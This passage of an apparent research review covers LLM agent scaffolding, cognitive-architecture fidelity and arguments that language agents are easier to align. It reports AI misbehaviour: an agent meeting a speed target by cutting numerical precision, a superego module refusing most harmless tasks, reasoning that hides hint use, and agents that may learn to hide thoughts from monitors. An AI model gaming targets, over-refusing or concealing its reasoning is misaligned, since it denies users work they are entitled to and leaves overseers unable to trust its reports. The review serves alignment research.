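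The specialised scaffold's lead over the stop-and-report agent shrank from about 18 points with GPT-5.5 to 7 with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, but there was also less room to improve. The scaffold closed 28 percent of the gap to a perfect score in the weakest configuration and 76 percent in the strongest. Whether it matters less to the stronger model therefore depends on whether the gain is measured in points or as a share of that gap. The scaffold also used more computation than the stop-and-report agent, about 4.5 times as much in the weakest configuration and 1.5 times as much in the strongest. As with the retry baselines for reflection, a fair test would give the simpler agent the same budget.

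Past experience also affected the two models differently. Solving seven practice mazes first lowered GPT-5.5's score on the real maze by 2.4 to 8.5 points. The same practice raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about 2 points at extra high effort, but results were mixed at maximum effort.

### The case that training absorbs scaffolding

Early scaffolds had to run a model's code, record what it had tried and tell it what to do next, because a single model call could do none of this. Developers now train models to work through long sessions with tools. Brilliantov and colleagues argue that this training replaces much of the hand-written scaffolding. Their records support this, showing that GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 explored a range of techniques early in a session, then reused their code and concentrated on improving the score, with no scaffold directing the search. A more direct test would compare one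 model before and after such training, with and without each scaffold component.

*DCAS* (2026) similarly argues that planning should become a trained ability instead of a fixed part of the scaffold. Training can reduce a model's need for a scaffold, but the paper also shows a possible drawback. A model trained in one scaffold picks up that scaffold's planning conventions, so it can become dependent on them and do worse in another scaffold.

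On this view, developers should first remove prompts that tell a model to plan, reflect or search. They would keep tools and some way to save work, but let the model decide how to use them.

### The case for lasting external structure

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why a scaffold can be hard for a model to absorb. Suppose an agent has a map of one-way streets and must decide whether it can drive from A to B. The scaffold keeps a list of the places the agent can reach, starting with A. For each place, it queries the model for the streets that lead out and adds any new places to the list, until it reaches B or runs out of streets. Each query is trivial, and the scaffold can make as many as it needs.

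A model without the scaffold has to solve the whole problem using a fixed number of layers. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory (NL ⊄ TC⁰) is true, no such model of reasonable size can answer correctly for every map, even if it can write a chain of reasoning whose length grows only logarithmically with the map's size.

Their experiments fit the theory. A scaffold that called Qwen3-1.7B 85 times per problem solved 43.6 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems. The same model, trained on records of those runs but answering in one pass, levelled off near 36 percent. The gap closed when the model had four billion parameters and, in other tests, when the scaffold was simpler or the chain of reasoning was longer. The obstacle therefore applies to a model of a given size with limited room to reason. It gives less reason to expect a large model reasoning at length to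 always need an external search.

Other components supply things that more reasoning can't replace. No model can work out that Ben is off on Fridays without being given that information. Recent models also benefit from access to the outside world. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), models controlled a robot arm either through direct commands or by writing programs that could call vision and movement tools. When they wrote programs, success rose from 30 to 65 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 65 to 77 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

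Memory helps some strong models too. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that removing stored images, the index, saved procedures or consolidation lowered GPT-6 Astra's scores. The reduced versions scored between 8.7 and 9.7, too close together to rank the four parts. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes another team's ablation of a coding scaffold, in which long-term memory added 5.6 points and tools added 3.3, while changing only the system prompt lowered the score by 2.3.

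An independent check can catch an agent that meets its target in the wrong way. In *ForgeTrain* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote software for training language models. Without the scaffold, it sped up one program by lowering the precision of the calculations, which left it unclear whether training would work as well. When the researchers removed only the explicit quality criteria in a second test, the agent became too cautious and ruled out legitimate changes. Its software used about 37 percent of the hardware's capacity, compared with 46.1 percent under the full scaffold.

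The two views agree about tools and disagree most about planning and checking.

| Component | If training absorbs scaffolding | If external structure keeps its value | Evidence from recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to plan or reflect | Mostly disappear | Survive where they change when the agent stops or reconsiders | Often no clear gain; stopping to report helped in games |
| Managed search and teams | The model organises its own work | Last for searches too long for the model | No gain in machine learning competitions |
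| Memory | Becomes files that the model manages | Lasts, because the model lacks the information | Still useful when it holds something the task needs |
| Tools | Last | Last | Large gains from running code and controlling a robot |
| Control and checks in code | Matter less as models become reliable | Last, because the model can misjudge its own work | Gains from scripted restarts and quality criteria |

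Stronger models may also build scaffolds for weaker ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model wrote scaffolds to help a weaker one answer questions about what other people believe. The best scaffold raised accuracy by 42.3 points to 91.2 percent, close to the 93.9 percent of a hand-built scaffold inspired by human reasoning. Scaffolds tended to score higher when ordinary code answered more of the questions. Stronger target models had less room to improve, and their scaffolds also had to avoid changing answers that were already right.

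## How faithfully are the cited theories implemented?

Papers on language models often cite psychology, but a citation doesn't show that the software works as the theory describes. A detailed comparison from 2026 found that agents reproduce many individual mechanisms from older cognitive architectures, but usually omit the links between them that the originals relied on. Other borrowings are looser, such as the forgetting curve in the memory system MemoryBank, which has a different shape from the human data behind it. More faithful copies don't necessarily work better, though, and the two experiments that come closest to testing this favoured the less faithful version.

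### What the citation counts show

In *The Incomplete Bridge*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched 25,843 papers from seven leading AI venues, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 3,962 mentioned language models in the title or abstract, and 1,006 of those cited at least one psychology paper. Those 1,006 papers cited 2,544 psychology papers in total. Dual-process theories received the most citations (434), followed by theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want (309).

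These numbers are rough. A language model judged which theories each psychology paper involved from its title and abstract. The total for theory of mind adds the counts for two groups of psychology papers, 121 and 188, so an AI paper that cites both groups seems to be counted twice. Many citations also have nothing to do with how a system works. For example, the first two papers on the list of the ten most cited psychology papers are about measuring agreement between raters, a statistic researchers use to check human labels.

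Jiang and colleagues then looked closely at papers that cite work on theory of mind, and found four common kinds of misuse:

- Overgeneralizing a concept. Some papers treat two tests as equivalent although one asks what Sally believes and the other asks what Sally believes about Anne's belief.
- Citing only famous studies, such as one on chimpanzees from 1978, when less famous work on how the ability develops in stages would fit better.
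- Misreading findings. Some papers cite children's eye movements as evidence of an implicit theory of mind without mentioning that psychologists dispute this.
- Relying on other AI papers' summaries of the psychology, which can spread one misreading through many papers.

The case study doesn't report how often each kind occurs, and much of the work it covers tests models for theory of mind instead of building it into agents. Jiang and colleagues also don't estimate what share of papers implement a theory faithfully. *A Review of Incorporating Psychological Theories in LLMs* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is broader and traces how six branches of psychology are used at different stages of model development. Measuring fidelity, however, requires comparing each system's mechanism with the one in the theory.

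### Five levels of depth

Fan and Lan compared ten cognitive architectures, eight general frameworks for running agents, and 42 systems that each focus on one mechanism. They included work up to 26 July 2026. For each mechanism, they recorded what information it uses, what triggers it, what it changes, what persists afterwards, and whether the outcome affects later behaviour. A shared name or a similar diagram was not enough for a match. They then graded how deeply the modern system implements the mechanism. The last column of the table below applies their levels to an agent that intends to hold the project meeting on Tuesday at 3.

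| Level | What the software has | The "intention" in the meeting example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea or label | The prompt tells the model that it has intentions |
| D1 | An operation with a similar role | The model can call a function named "set intention" |
| D2 | Explicit records and parts | The scaffold stores the slot, the reason for it and its status |
| D3 | A trigger that makes the mechanism act | Code blocks any other booking until a release condition holds |
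| D4 | A rule that changes with experience | After several failed bookings, the code reconsiders sooner |

Many agents reach D2 but not D3. Fan and Lan argue that these agents usually lack authority, since they have the record but nothing in the software has to follow it.

Fan and Lan separately code how each similarity arose. The highest category requires the modern source to name the older architecture and connect it to the mechanism. Only one of the 19 entries in their detailed list qualifies, the one for agents that combine BDI with a language model. The rest show that a system does something similar to Soar or ACT-R, whether or not its developers had either in mind. The study is therefore better evidence of which old mechanisms now exist in agents than of whether developers follow the theories they cite.

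### Four common look-alikes

Fan and Lan use four tests to reject superficial matches, each of which pairs a common software feature with a mechanism it resembles.

In a global workspace, messages compete for limited room, and only the winning message reaches all the agents. If separate agents for calendars, rooms and email post everything they find to a shared channel, that channel is a message bus rather than a global workspace, because every message gets through without competing.

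A checkpoint saves the agent's state so that it can resume after a crash, while a Soar impasse arises when Soar can't choose its next action. Soar records the kind of failure, such as a tie between choosing Tuesday and choosing Thursday, opens a separate subproblem to settle it, and returns the answer to the main task.

A BDI intention requires a lasting commitment and a rule for reconsidering it. A handoff between agents does not meet this definition, because an agent that receives a booking with all its details is still free to drop it.

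Metacognitive control is control over the agent's own reasoning, which a guardrail does not provide. A guardrail might stop the agent from emailing the whole company. MIDCA's monitoring loop would also diagnose why the agent's method led to that email, and could switch to another method.

### Results by architecture

The table lists the deepest implementation that Fan and Lan found for each architecture, with one example.

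| Architecture and mechanism | Level | Example | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R: memories and actions compete on learned values | D4 | AgeMem, trained to decide what to store and discard | One rule linking a memory's activation, its retrieval time and the value of acting on it |
| Soar: solves a subproblem when stuck and saves the solution | D4 | Reflexion | A protected subproblem, and conditions for reusing its solution safely |
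| LIDA: information competes for a workspace | D4 | DyLAN, which learns which agents to keep in a team | Learning which information to broadcast |
| MIDCA: a monitor changes the reasoning method | D4 | AFlow, which revises workflows between trials | Changing the method during a task |
| CLARION: explicit rules and practised skills improve each other | D4 | SCALAR, which corrects written skill descriptions from experience | Knowing when to trust the practised skill |
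| ICARUS: larger skills consist of smaller ones | D4 | GraSP, which checks each step of a skill and repairs failures | Evidence from more kinds of task |
| BDI: intentions persist until a release condition | D3 | The helpline training agent | A procedure for reconsidering that works in any domain |
| EPIC: mental processors have delays and bottlenecks | D3 | AIOS, which schedules agents' use of resources | Interrupting work according to both cost and risk |
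| Sigma: uncertainty carries through all reasoning | D3 | KnowNo, which asks for help when unsure | One measure of uncertainty shared by memory, planning and action |
| Hearsay-II: specialists build a shared partial solution | D2 | AutoGen, which passes messages between agents | Choosing who works next from the state of the solution |

Six of the ten architectures reach D4, the top level, but D4 means only that some part of the mechanism learns. Reflexion reaches it only because a failure changes its later behaviour. Its lessons don't come from a separate subproblem, and nothing specifies when they apply. DyLAN reaches it because it learns which agents to include, but in LIDA pieces of information compete, not agents.

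The scale also suits some theories better than others. Learning is secondary in EPIC, and BDI doesn't prescribe a particular way to learn, so a faithful implementation of either might not need to go deeper than D3.

According to Fan and Lan, agents mainly lack connections between mechanisms. They first identified six combinations that no modern system seemed to have. They eliminated one after searching for the nearest existing system, because GraSP already chooses among skills, checks each step, repairs failures and replans if the repairs fail. The parts of the other five combinations exist separately, but none of the reviewed systems puts them together. One reason is that developers design memory, scheduling and error handling as replaceable parts with separate controls, so a memory system that learns what matters can't interrupt a scheduler that doesn't share its information.

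These grades are provisional because they come from a single coder. Fan and Lan have prepared material for a second coder but report no measure of agreement. The table also shows the deepest case found, so one experimental system can raise the grade for a whole row. The 42 systems were chosen for their mechanisms, so they probably implement the theories more deeply than the average agent does. The eight general frameworks mostly provide places for such rules, like a way to pause and resume, and leave the rules to the developer.

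### A forgetting curve with the wrong shape

MemoryBank, a memory store for chatbots, shows how a component can act automatically and still differ from the theory it cites. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, wanted an AI companion to seem more natural by letting old, rarely used memories fade. The retention R of a memory is:

R = e^(−t/S)

Here t is the elapsed time and S is the memory's strength, which starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to S and resets t to 0, so the memory fades more slowly. Zhong and colleagues present this formula as the Ebbinghaus forgetting curve, although they call their model exploratory and highly simplified. They don't give a unit for t.

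The curve is named after Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested his own memory in 1879 and 1880. He learned series of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and learned them again. He measured "savings", the share of the original learning time that he no longer needed. If a series takes ten minutes to learn and six to relearn, the savings are 40 percent. In 1885, Ebbinghaus, in *Memory*, summarised his results with this equation, where t is in minutes:

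savings (%) = 100 × 1.84 / ((log₁₀ t)^1.25 + 1.84)

After one day, t is 1,440 minutes and its logarithm is 3.158. Raising that to the power 1.25 gives 4.21, so the savings are 184 / (4.21 + 1.84), or 30.4 percent. Ebbinghaus offered the equation only as a summary of one person's results under particular conditions.

*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment, with Dros spending 70 hours learning and relearning lists. The table compares the original and replication data with both formulas. The MemoryBank values are for a memory that has never been recalled (S = 1), calculated once with t in days and once with t in hours.

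| Delay | Ebbinghaus's data | Dros's data | Ebbinghaus's equation | MemoryBank, days | MemoryBank, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58.2% | 47.2% | 57.0% | 98.6% | 71.7% |
| 1 hour | 44.2% | 37.3% | 47.3% | 95.9% | 36.8% |
| 9 hours | 35.8% | 27.6% | 34.4% | 68.7% | 0.01% |
| 1 day | 33.7% | 31.7% | 30.4% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 2 days | 27.8% | 23.0% | 28.1% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| 6 days | 25.4% | 16.8% | 24.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
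| 31 days | 21.1% | 4.1% | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In people, savings on relearning drop steeply within an hour and then level off. *100 Years of Forgetting* (Rubin and Wenzel, 1996) also describes this shape as classic. Under MemoryBank's formula, the remaining memory instead shrinks by the same fraction in each unit of time. If t is measured in days, almost nothing is lost in the first hour and almost everything is lost within a week. If t is measured in hours, the memory is gone by the next morning.

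Choosing a different S doesn't fix this. An S of about 37 minutes matches Ebbinghaus's result after 20 minutes but leaves almost nothing after nine hours. An S of about 20 days matches his result after 31 days but gives 95 percent retention after one day. Murre and Dros fitted several equations to Ebbinghaus's data and three replications, and a single exponential did far worse than the others on all four datasets, even with two adjustable parameters. The better equations, including a power function, a sum of two exponentials and Ebbinghaus's own, fitted about equally well on average.

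Two points count in MemoryBank's favour. First, savings and retention are different quantities, since someone who can't recall a list may still relearn it faster, so the table can only compare the shapes of the curves. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022) proves that savings, unlike some other measures, don't depend on how strongly the person first learned the material. Second, averaging affects the shape of a curve. If some memories fade quickly and others slowly, their average can level off even if each one fades exponentially. An exponential could therefore suit individual records of different strengths. However, MemoryBank gives every new record the same strength, so all the records that are never retrieved fade at the same rate.

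The mistake persists in newer products. OceanBase's *From Neurons to Code*, which explains the design of the company's PowerMem memory system, gives Ebbinghaus's equation and then states that an exponential approximates the data just as well. FadeMem's long-term layer is closer to Ebbinghaus's findings because its forgetting slows over time, but forgetting in its short-term layer speeds up.

### Nine components compared

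Fan and Lan graded some of the systems discussed in earlier sections. The other grades below come from informally applying their scale to published descriptions, and another reader might grade some systems one level higher or lower.

| Component | Compared with | Level | What it has | What it lacks | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Memory" block in Liu's 32-combination experiment | Human memory | D0 | An instruction to track facts | Any store | Informal reading |
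| "Episodic memory" in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* | Tulving's episodic memory | D1 | A log of recent actions and messages | Lasting records of particular events | Informal reading |
| Decision step in *From Blueprint to Reality* | BDI | D2 | Separate beliefs, desires and intentions | A rule for keeping or dropping intentions | Informal reading |
| Retrieval in Generative Agents | ACT-R's memory activation | D3 | Code that ranks all memories and passes on the best | Retrieval times; learning which memories proved useful | Informal reading |
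| Forgetting in MemoryBank | Ebbinghaus's curve | D3 | Automatic fading, slowed by recall | The shape of the human curve | Informal reading |
| Switching in SwiftSage | Dual-process theory | D3 | Rules that hand control to a slow model | A slow process that can doubt a fast answer without a preset trigger | Informal reading |
| Global Workspace Agents | LIDA | D3 | Limited space, selection and broadcast | Learning what to broadcast | Fan and Lan |
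| Lessons in Reflexion | Soar's saved solutions | D4 | Failures that change later attempts | Separate subproblems and conditions for reuse | Fan and Lan |
| Skill library in Voyager | ICARUS's skills | D4 | Tested programs that the agent reuses | A reliable way to tell when a skill applies | Fan and Lan |

In these systems, psychological names are a poor guide to how deeply a theory is implemented. *From Blueprint to Reality* explicitly uses BDI terms but reaches only D2. Reflexion and Voyager have the highest grades, yet Fan and Lan classify both as solving a similar problem in a different way, with no documented borrowing from Soar or ICARUS.

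One weakness of the scale is that it measures how much control a mechanism has over the agent but not whether the mechanism follows the cited theory, so someone still has to check that separately. MemoryBank's forgetting rule qualifies for D3 because it runs automatically, and replacing its formula with Ebbinghaus's equation would not change the grade.

### Does fidelity matter?

An engineer might reply that a metaphor only has to suggest a useful design. Han and colleagues argue that many memory failures come from putting different kinds of information into one searchable store or summary. Terms from psychology prompt a designer to ask whether an item is an event, a fact, a temporary note or a procedure, and whether it should be kept after the current session. The designer can use the answers even if the system doesn't work like the brain.

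Copying a theory faithfully can also reproduce human limitations that don't help the agent. EPIC includes the delays of human perception and movement because it is meant to predict how long people take. Adding the same delays to a scheduling agent would only make it slower. Fan and Lan accept that a mechanism that helps model human thought may be unnecessary overhead in an agent.

The wrong forgetting curve may be good enough, depending on how the software uses it. If a store has room for 1,000 records of equal strength and deletes those with the lowest retention, MemoryBank's formula and Ebbinghaus's equation would both keep the newest records, because both curves always fall with age. If the store instead deletes any record whose retention drops below 5 percent, MemoryBank's formula with t in days would remove an unused record after three days. Ebbinghaus's equation, extended far beyond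 the month he measured, would keep it for hundreds of billions of years, so the less faithful formula is more practical for saving space.

The shape of the forgetting curve matters more if the software is supposed to resemble a person, which is why MemoryBank included forgetting. With t in days, it will almost certainly have completely forgotten a conversation from last week that hasn't come up since, which would seem unnatural in a friend.

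Fidelity also matters when a developer uses psychological research as a reason to expect a component to work, because evidence that a mechanism helps people is weak evidence that software sharing only the mechanism's name will work. Jiang and colleagues warn that oversimplified theories can lead researchers to overestimate what a system understands. They point out that AI research often treats beliefs and desires as fixed data, whereas psychologists study theory of mind as an ability that develops and depends on context.

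The direct test would compare a faithful version of a mechanism with a loose one in the same agent. LLM-ACTR is an obvious candidate. Fan and Lan describe it as a language model combined with control similar to ACT-R's and list it as an explicit bridge between the two traditions, but they give no results for it. They also do not claim in their review that older mechanisms improve performance.

Two experiments described earlier come close to such a test. In one, a dream-like rewrite of an agent's memory led to lower recall than an accurate rewrite. In the other, merging similar records into summaries hurt accuracy far more than deleting duplicates did, although merging is closer to the theory of consolidation. Both experiments mainly tested memory for details, and the faithful versions might have done better on a test that required generalizing to new situations.

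Fan and Lan propose a more systematic approach that keeps the model, prompt, tools and budget the same and removes one layer of a mechanism at a time. For the meeting agent's intention, the first ablation would delete the stored record. The second would keep the record as a log but stop the code from enforcing it. The third would keep enforcement but turn off the rule's learning. Comparing these with the full version would show whether the benefit comes from having the information, from having to obey it or from learning when to reconsider.

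Fan and Lan would also reject an older mechanism if a simpler one performed as well, within a margin set in advance, and used no more resources. A workspace would have to outperform an ordinary search that returns the few best matches, and Soar-style recovery would have to outperform simply trying again. They propose these tests for future work and have not run them.

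## Why do some expect scaffolding to make agents easier to align?

Some researchers expect scaffolding to help with alignment because it keeps an agent's goals and plans in ordinary language, where people can set, read and correct them. The evidence partly supports this. Agents often act on the text in their prompts, but their written reasoning often leaves out what influenced them, and it is uncertain whether a goal in a prompt outweighs tendencies from training. Models can also now do much of what scaffolds did in 2023, which has made one of the main defenders of this approach less optimistic.

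### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), compare language agents with agents that learn their goals from rewards. They use Generative Agents as their main example and are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to be an agent that can make and pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

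1. A developer can give a language agent its goal in an ordinary sentence, and the language model knows what such sentences usually mean.
2. The scaffold stores the agent's beliefs, desires and plans as sentences, and its code makes those sentences determine what the agent does.
3. People, or weaker AI systems, can therefore read the plans and stop a dangerous agent.
4. Developers can build AGI in this form and have commercial reasons to do so.
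5. Language agents therefore make it less likely that people will lose control of AGI with catastrophic results.

The first premise concerns two known problems with rewards. First, a reward may not capture what the developer wants. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. Second, an agent may learn the wrong goal from a good reward. An agent trained to open chests in an environment where keys were scarce kept collecting keys when it had more than enough. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to avoid both mistakes, because a developer can tell it to stack the bricks or explain that keys are only for opening chests.

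They illustrate the possible benefit with probabilities from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who broke the risk into steps. Each probability below is conditional on AGI existing and the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | With large reductions | With smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that avoids seeking power is much harder to build than AGI that doesn't | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
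| Some AGI systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The reductions are based on judgment, and they depend on one another. The third step applies only if safe AGI proved hard to build and some systems seek power. In that case, plain-language goals have already failed to keep those agents safe, which is a reason to be less confident that their written plans will reveal their power-seeking.

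### Herd's argument

Seth Herd worked on neural network models of the brain for about 23 years before turning to alignment. Two of his posts from 2023, *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* and *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, make a more practical case:

1. Language model agents are a likely route to AGI.
2. A scaffold can state an agent's goals in plain language, including goals such as avoiding harm and accepting correction, and repeat them as often as necessary.
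3. Before the agent acts, the scaffold can have a fresh instance of the model review the plan, without the history that led to it.
4. A harmful plan then has to get past several separate model calls, and people can inspect the text of all of them.
5. The same checks catch ordinary mistakes, so developers have a reason to use them even if they care little about alignment.
6. Such agents are therefore easier to align than other kinds of AGI that developers are likely to build.

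Suppose the meeting agent plans to free a room by cancelling another team's booking. The scaffold gives the plan and the goals to a fresh instance and prompts it for the worst possible side effect. It then prompts other instances to estimate how likely that side effect is, and ordinary code averages their answers. If the harm is too serious and too likely, the scaffold requests a new plan or asks the user.

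Herd points out several weaknesses in internal review. The reviewer has the same blind spots as the planner, and the planner might sway it by describing a plan as "very safe and beneficial." Developers will also be tempted to weaken a reviewer that rejects too many plans. Herd therefore doesn't consider internal review reliable enough for an agent to run unsupervised, and would add outside review and alignment training.

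### Alignment, legibility, reliability and obedience

An agent is legible if people can tell from its records what it is doing and why. It is reliable if it consistently carries out its tasks correctly, and obedient if it does what it is told. An agent can have all three properties without being aligned. If a user tells the meeting agent to read Ben's private messages to find out when he is free, the agent might write down that plan and carry it out perfectly every time, but it would still be doing harm.

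| Argument | What it mainly supports | What alignment would also require |
|---|---|---|
| Goals in plain language | Obedience | Instructions that are themselves good, and a model that interprets them as intended |
| Readable beliefs and plans | Legibility | Records that reveal the real plan, and someone who acts on them |
| Repeating the stated goals | Reliability and obedience | Goals that remain good in new situations |
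| Review before acting | Reliability | A reviewer that checks for harm and recognises it |

Kirk-Giannini accepts one such limit in a reply to a critic, Yum, who argues that aligning AI makes it more useful to malicious people. The original claim covers only catastrophes in which people lose control of AGI, not those caused by misuse. In *System 2 alignment* (2025), Herd also distinguishes controlling a model's tendencies, such as which requests it refuses, from aligning the goals of an agent that acts on its own.

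### Does the written state cause the action?

Jia's experiments showed that stored text can control an agent. It is harder to show that a model's stated reasons are its real ones. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that favours one option. If the hint changes the answer, the reasoning should mention it. Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the models disclosed their use of a hint in well under 20 percent of cases. Training that rewarded correct results raised the disclosure rate at first, but the rate soon levelled off. Chen and colleagues concluded that monitoring a model's reasoning can flag bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

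Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discussed an earlier version of this result but weren't strongly persuaded by it, replying that the models inside language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts and that they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The later results weaken the second reply. The first is doubtful too, because an agent that reads emails and web pages will come across plenty of text that pushes it towards a particular answer. A commenter on the online version of their essay raised a related worry: Paul Christiano, who had worked on a somewhat similar design, considered attacks on the underlying model and proposed defences with significant drawbacks.

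Faithfulness also varies a good deal. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though it used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. Other experiments test whether changing the written reasoning changes the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors to see whether the rest of the text follows them, and links the reasoning's causal role to task difficulty. Research covered in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* likewise found that answers depend more on the written steps for problems that take more computation and for models trained to reason. If this also holds for agents, a complicated harmful plan is more likely to show up in the text than a simple harmful act, such as deleting a file.

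A monitor doesn't always need to know an agent's true reasons. If the plan is to book Tuesday at 3, code can check that the agent books Tuesday at 3, whatever its motive. Herd similarly argues in *System 2 alignment* that a fresh instance of the model can judge a proposed action to some degree even if the agent's reasoning is unfaithful. He also warns that if such methods seem to work without faithful reasoning, it will be very hard to tell whether they really work.

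### Does the goal in the prompt outweigh training?

Stating a goal in plain language avoids having to write a reward for that task, but developers have already used rewards to train the model that receives it. The stated goal doesn't remove tendencies the model already has. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves mention that models trained on human approval tend to tell users what they want to hear, and that InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, explained how to steal without getting caught.

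Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a model that has developed goals of its own and could work them into a plan for a Valentine's Day party. They reply that the model wouldn't know its answers were controlling an agent, and that it could pursue a long-term scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. The first point no longer fits many agents, since developers now train models to use tools over long sessions and describe the tools in the prompt. The second is stronger, but it assumes that the notes mean what they appear to mean. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest two safeguards that don't depend on the model being unaware of its role. An older, trusted model could grade each plan for danger, or the agent could act only if ten instances of the model recommend the same plan.

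Herd's *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) describes a subtler problem. A well-behaved agent that finishes sorting product reviews might ask itself why it was doing that. It was sorting them to evaluate the product, and it was evaluating the product because the user asked. A capable reasoner might then ask why it does what users ask. Only a label separates the user's goal from the subgoals that the agent routinely questions, and its deeper goals exist only as tendencies in its weights. It might conclude that its goal is to be helpful, or it might dismiss the goal in its prompt as something a script keeps inserting, in which case repeating the goal more often wouldn't help.

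Experiments have not yet confirmed this argument. By September 2025, Herd had found none that directly studied models reasoning about their top-level goals. The closest was a 2024 study in which Lucassen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4-era models moved sensibly between subgoals and the goals above them. The goal drift experiments don't settle the question either, because the pressure on those agents came from other text in the prompt, not from training. A better test would train a tendency into a model, give the model a conflicting goal in its prompt, and vary how long it reasons before acting.

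### Does more deliberation lead to better conduct?

Herd expects deliberation to help because people make worse decisions when they don't stop to consider the consequences. His best example is OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. In one case, a user encoded a forbidden request in a cipher. The model decoded it, recognised that it broke the policy, and refused.

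Reasoning without reference to such a policy can have the opposite effect. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four Qwen3 models on harmful requests with thinking mode on and off. GPT-4.1 rated each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that scored 3 or more.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% |
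| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% |

With thinking on, the models often focused on doing the task well, for example by working out a detailed tutorial, and overlooked that the task was harmful. Yan and colleagues call this misalignment, but it could equally be called too much obedience, since the models were doing what the user asked.

The kind of reasoning also mattered. Yan and colleagues inserted a sentence that committed the model to a lazy style of reasoning, such as looking for simple confirmation of its first idea. Across eight models, this raised the rate of harmful responses by an average of about 10 percent compared with a control. But the control was an instruction to avoid that style, so part of the difference may come from the control making the models safer.

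Their other experiments concern training, not prompting. Training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised the average rate of harmful responses by about 5 points. The rate stayed almost unchanged when a copying task replaced the reasoning in the same problems. Training on longer worked solutions raised it by about 15 points when the solutions used lazy reasoning and by about 2 points when the researchers had removed that reasoning, although the two versions were similar in length. These results are a reason for caution in training reasoning models. They don't show that adding a review step to a scaffold makes an agent less safe, because a review step doesn't change the model's weights. Even the comparison with thinking on and off tested single responses, not agents, and didn't ask the models to check their answers against a rule.

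More deliberation doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning either. In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* (2026), Herd expects better self-monitoring to stabilise alignment, but reports discouraging evidence from other researchers. When Kargupta and colleagues inserted guidance on how to think into models' reasoning, performance fell almost as often as it rose. In another study, models expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a confident answer. A reviewer that notices a problem is useful only if the scaffold makes the agent respond to it.

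### Will the important thinking stay where people can read it?

Both arguments assumed that agents would improve largely through better scaffolds. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested that the safest path might be to keep a model at about the level of GPT-4 and give it better memory and tools. Developers have instead made the models themselves much stronger, partly by rewarding them for solving problems through long reasoning. This is reinforcement learning, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped language agents would replace. The contrast they relied on is now less clear, because today's agents take instructions in plain language but are also trained with reinforcement learning.

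An agent can still be legible after this change, but people have to read different text. In Generative Agents, the scaffold stored the plan and fed it back to the model. A reasoning model does much of its planning in text it writes for itself, so legibility depends more on whether that text faithfully reflects its reasoning. Herd worries that heavy training on reasoning could push the useful thinking into the model's internal states and leave the text almost unrelated to it.

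Herd has become less optimistic since 2023, when he called layered safeguards in language model agents the best chance available. In his 2025 post, he explains that he was optimistic because he expected scaffolding to be central to making models into competent agents, and that training methods with the same purpose seem more error-prone. He concludes that monitoring might postpone dangerous reasoning but probably won't prevent it indefinitely, since a capable agent could work out that something is reading its thoughts and learn to hide them.

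In his current overview, Herd still prefers language model agents to other routes to AGI because they reason in English and are easier to surround with checks. He now favours making instruction-following an agent's main goal, since people could then order the agent to help keep itself aligned, though he acknowledges that this would also let selfish people seize control. He thinks developers can probably align such agents until they are about as capable and independent as a person, but expects it to become much harder after that. He puts humanity's chance of long-term survival at around 50 percent.

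## Do modules meant to give an agent a conscience work?

Components meant to act as an agent's conscience usually reduce harmful actions or answers, at least on the tests their designers chose. There is much less evidence that they work because they resemble a conscience, because researchers have mostly compared them with no safeguard rather than with a plain safety instruction or an ordinary check of the same length. One "superego" module made agents refuse at least half of their harmless tasks until its designers rewrote its rules.

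### Artificial conscience in text games

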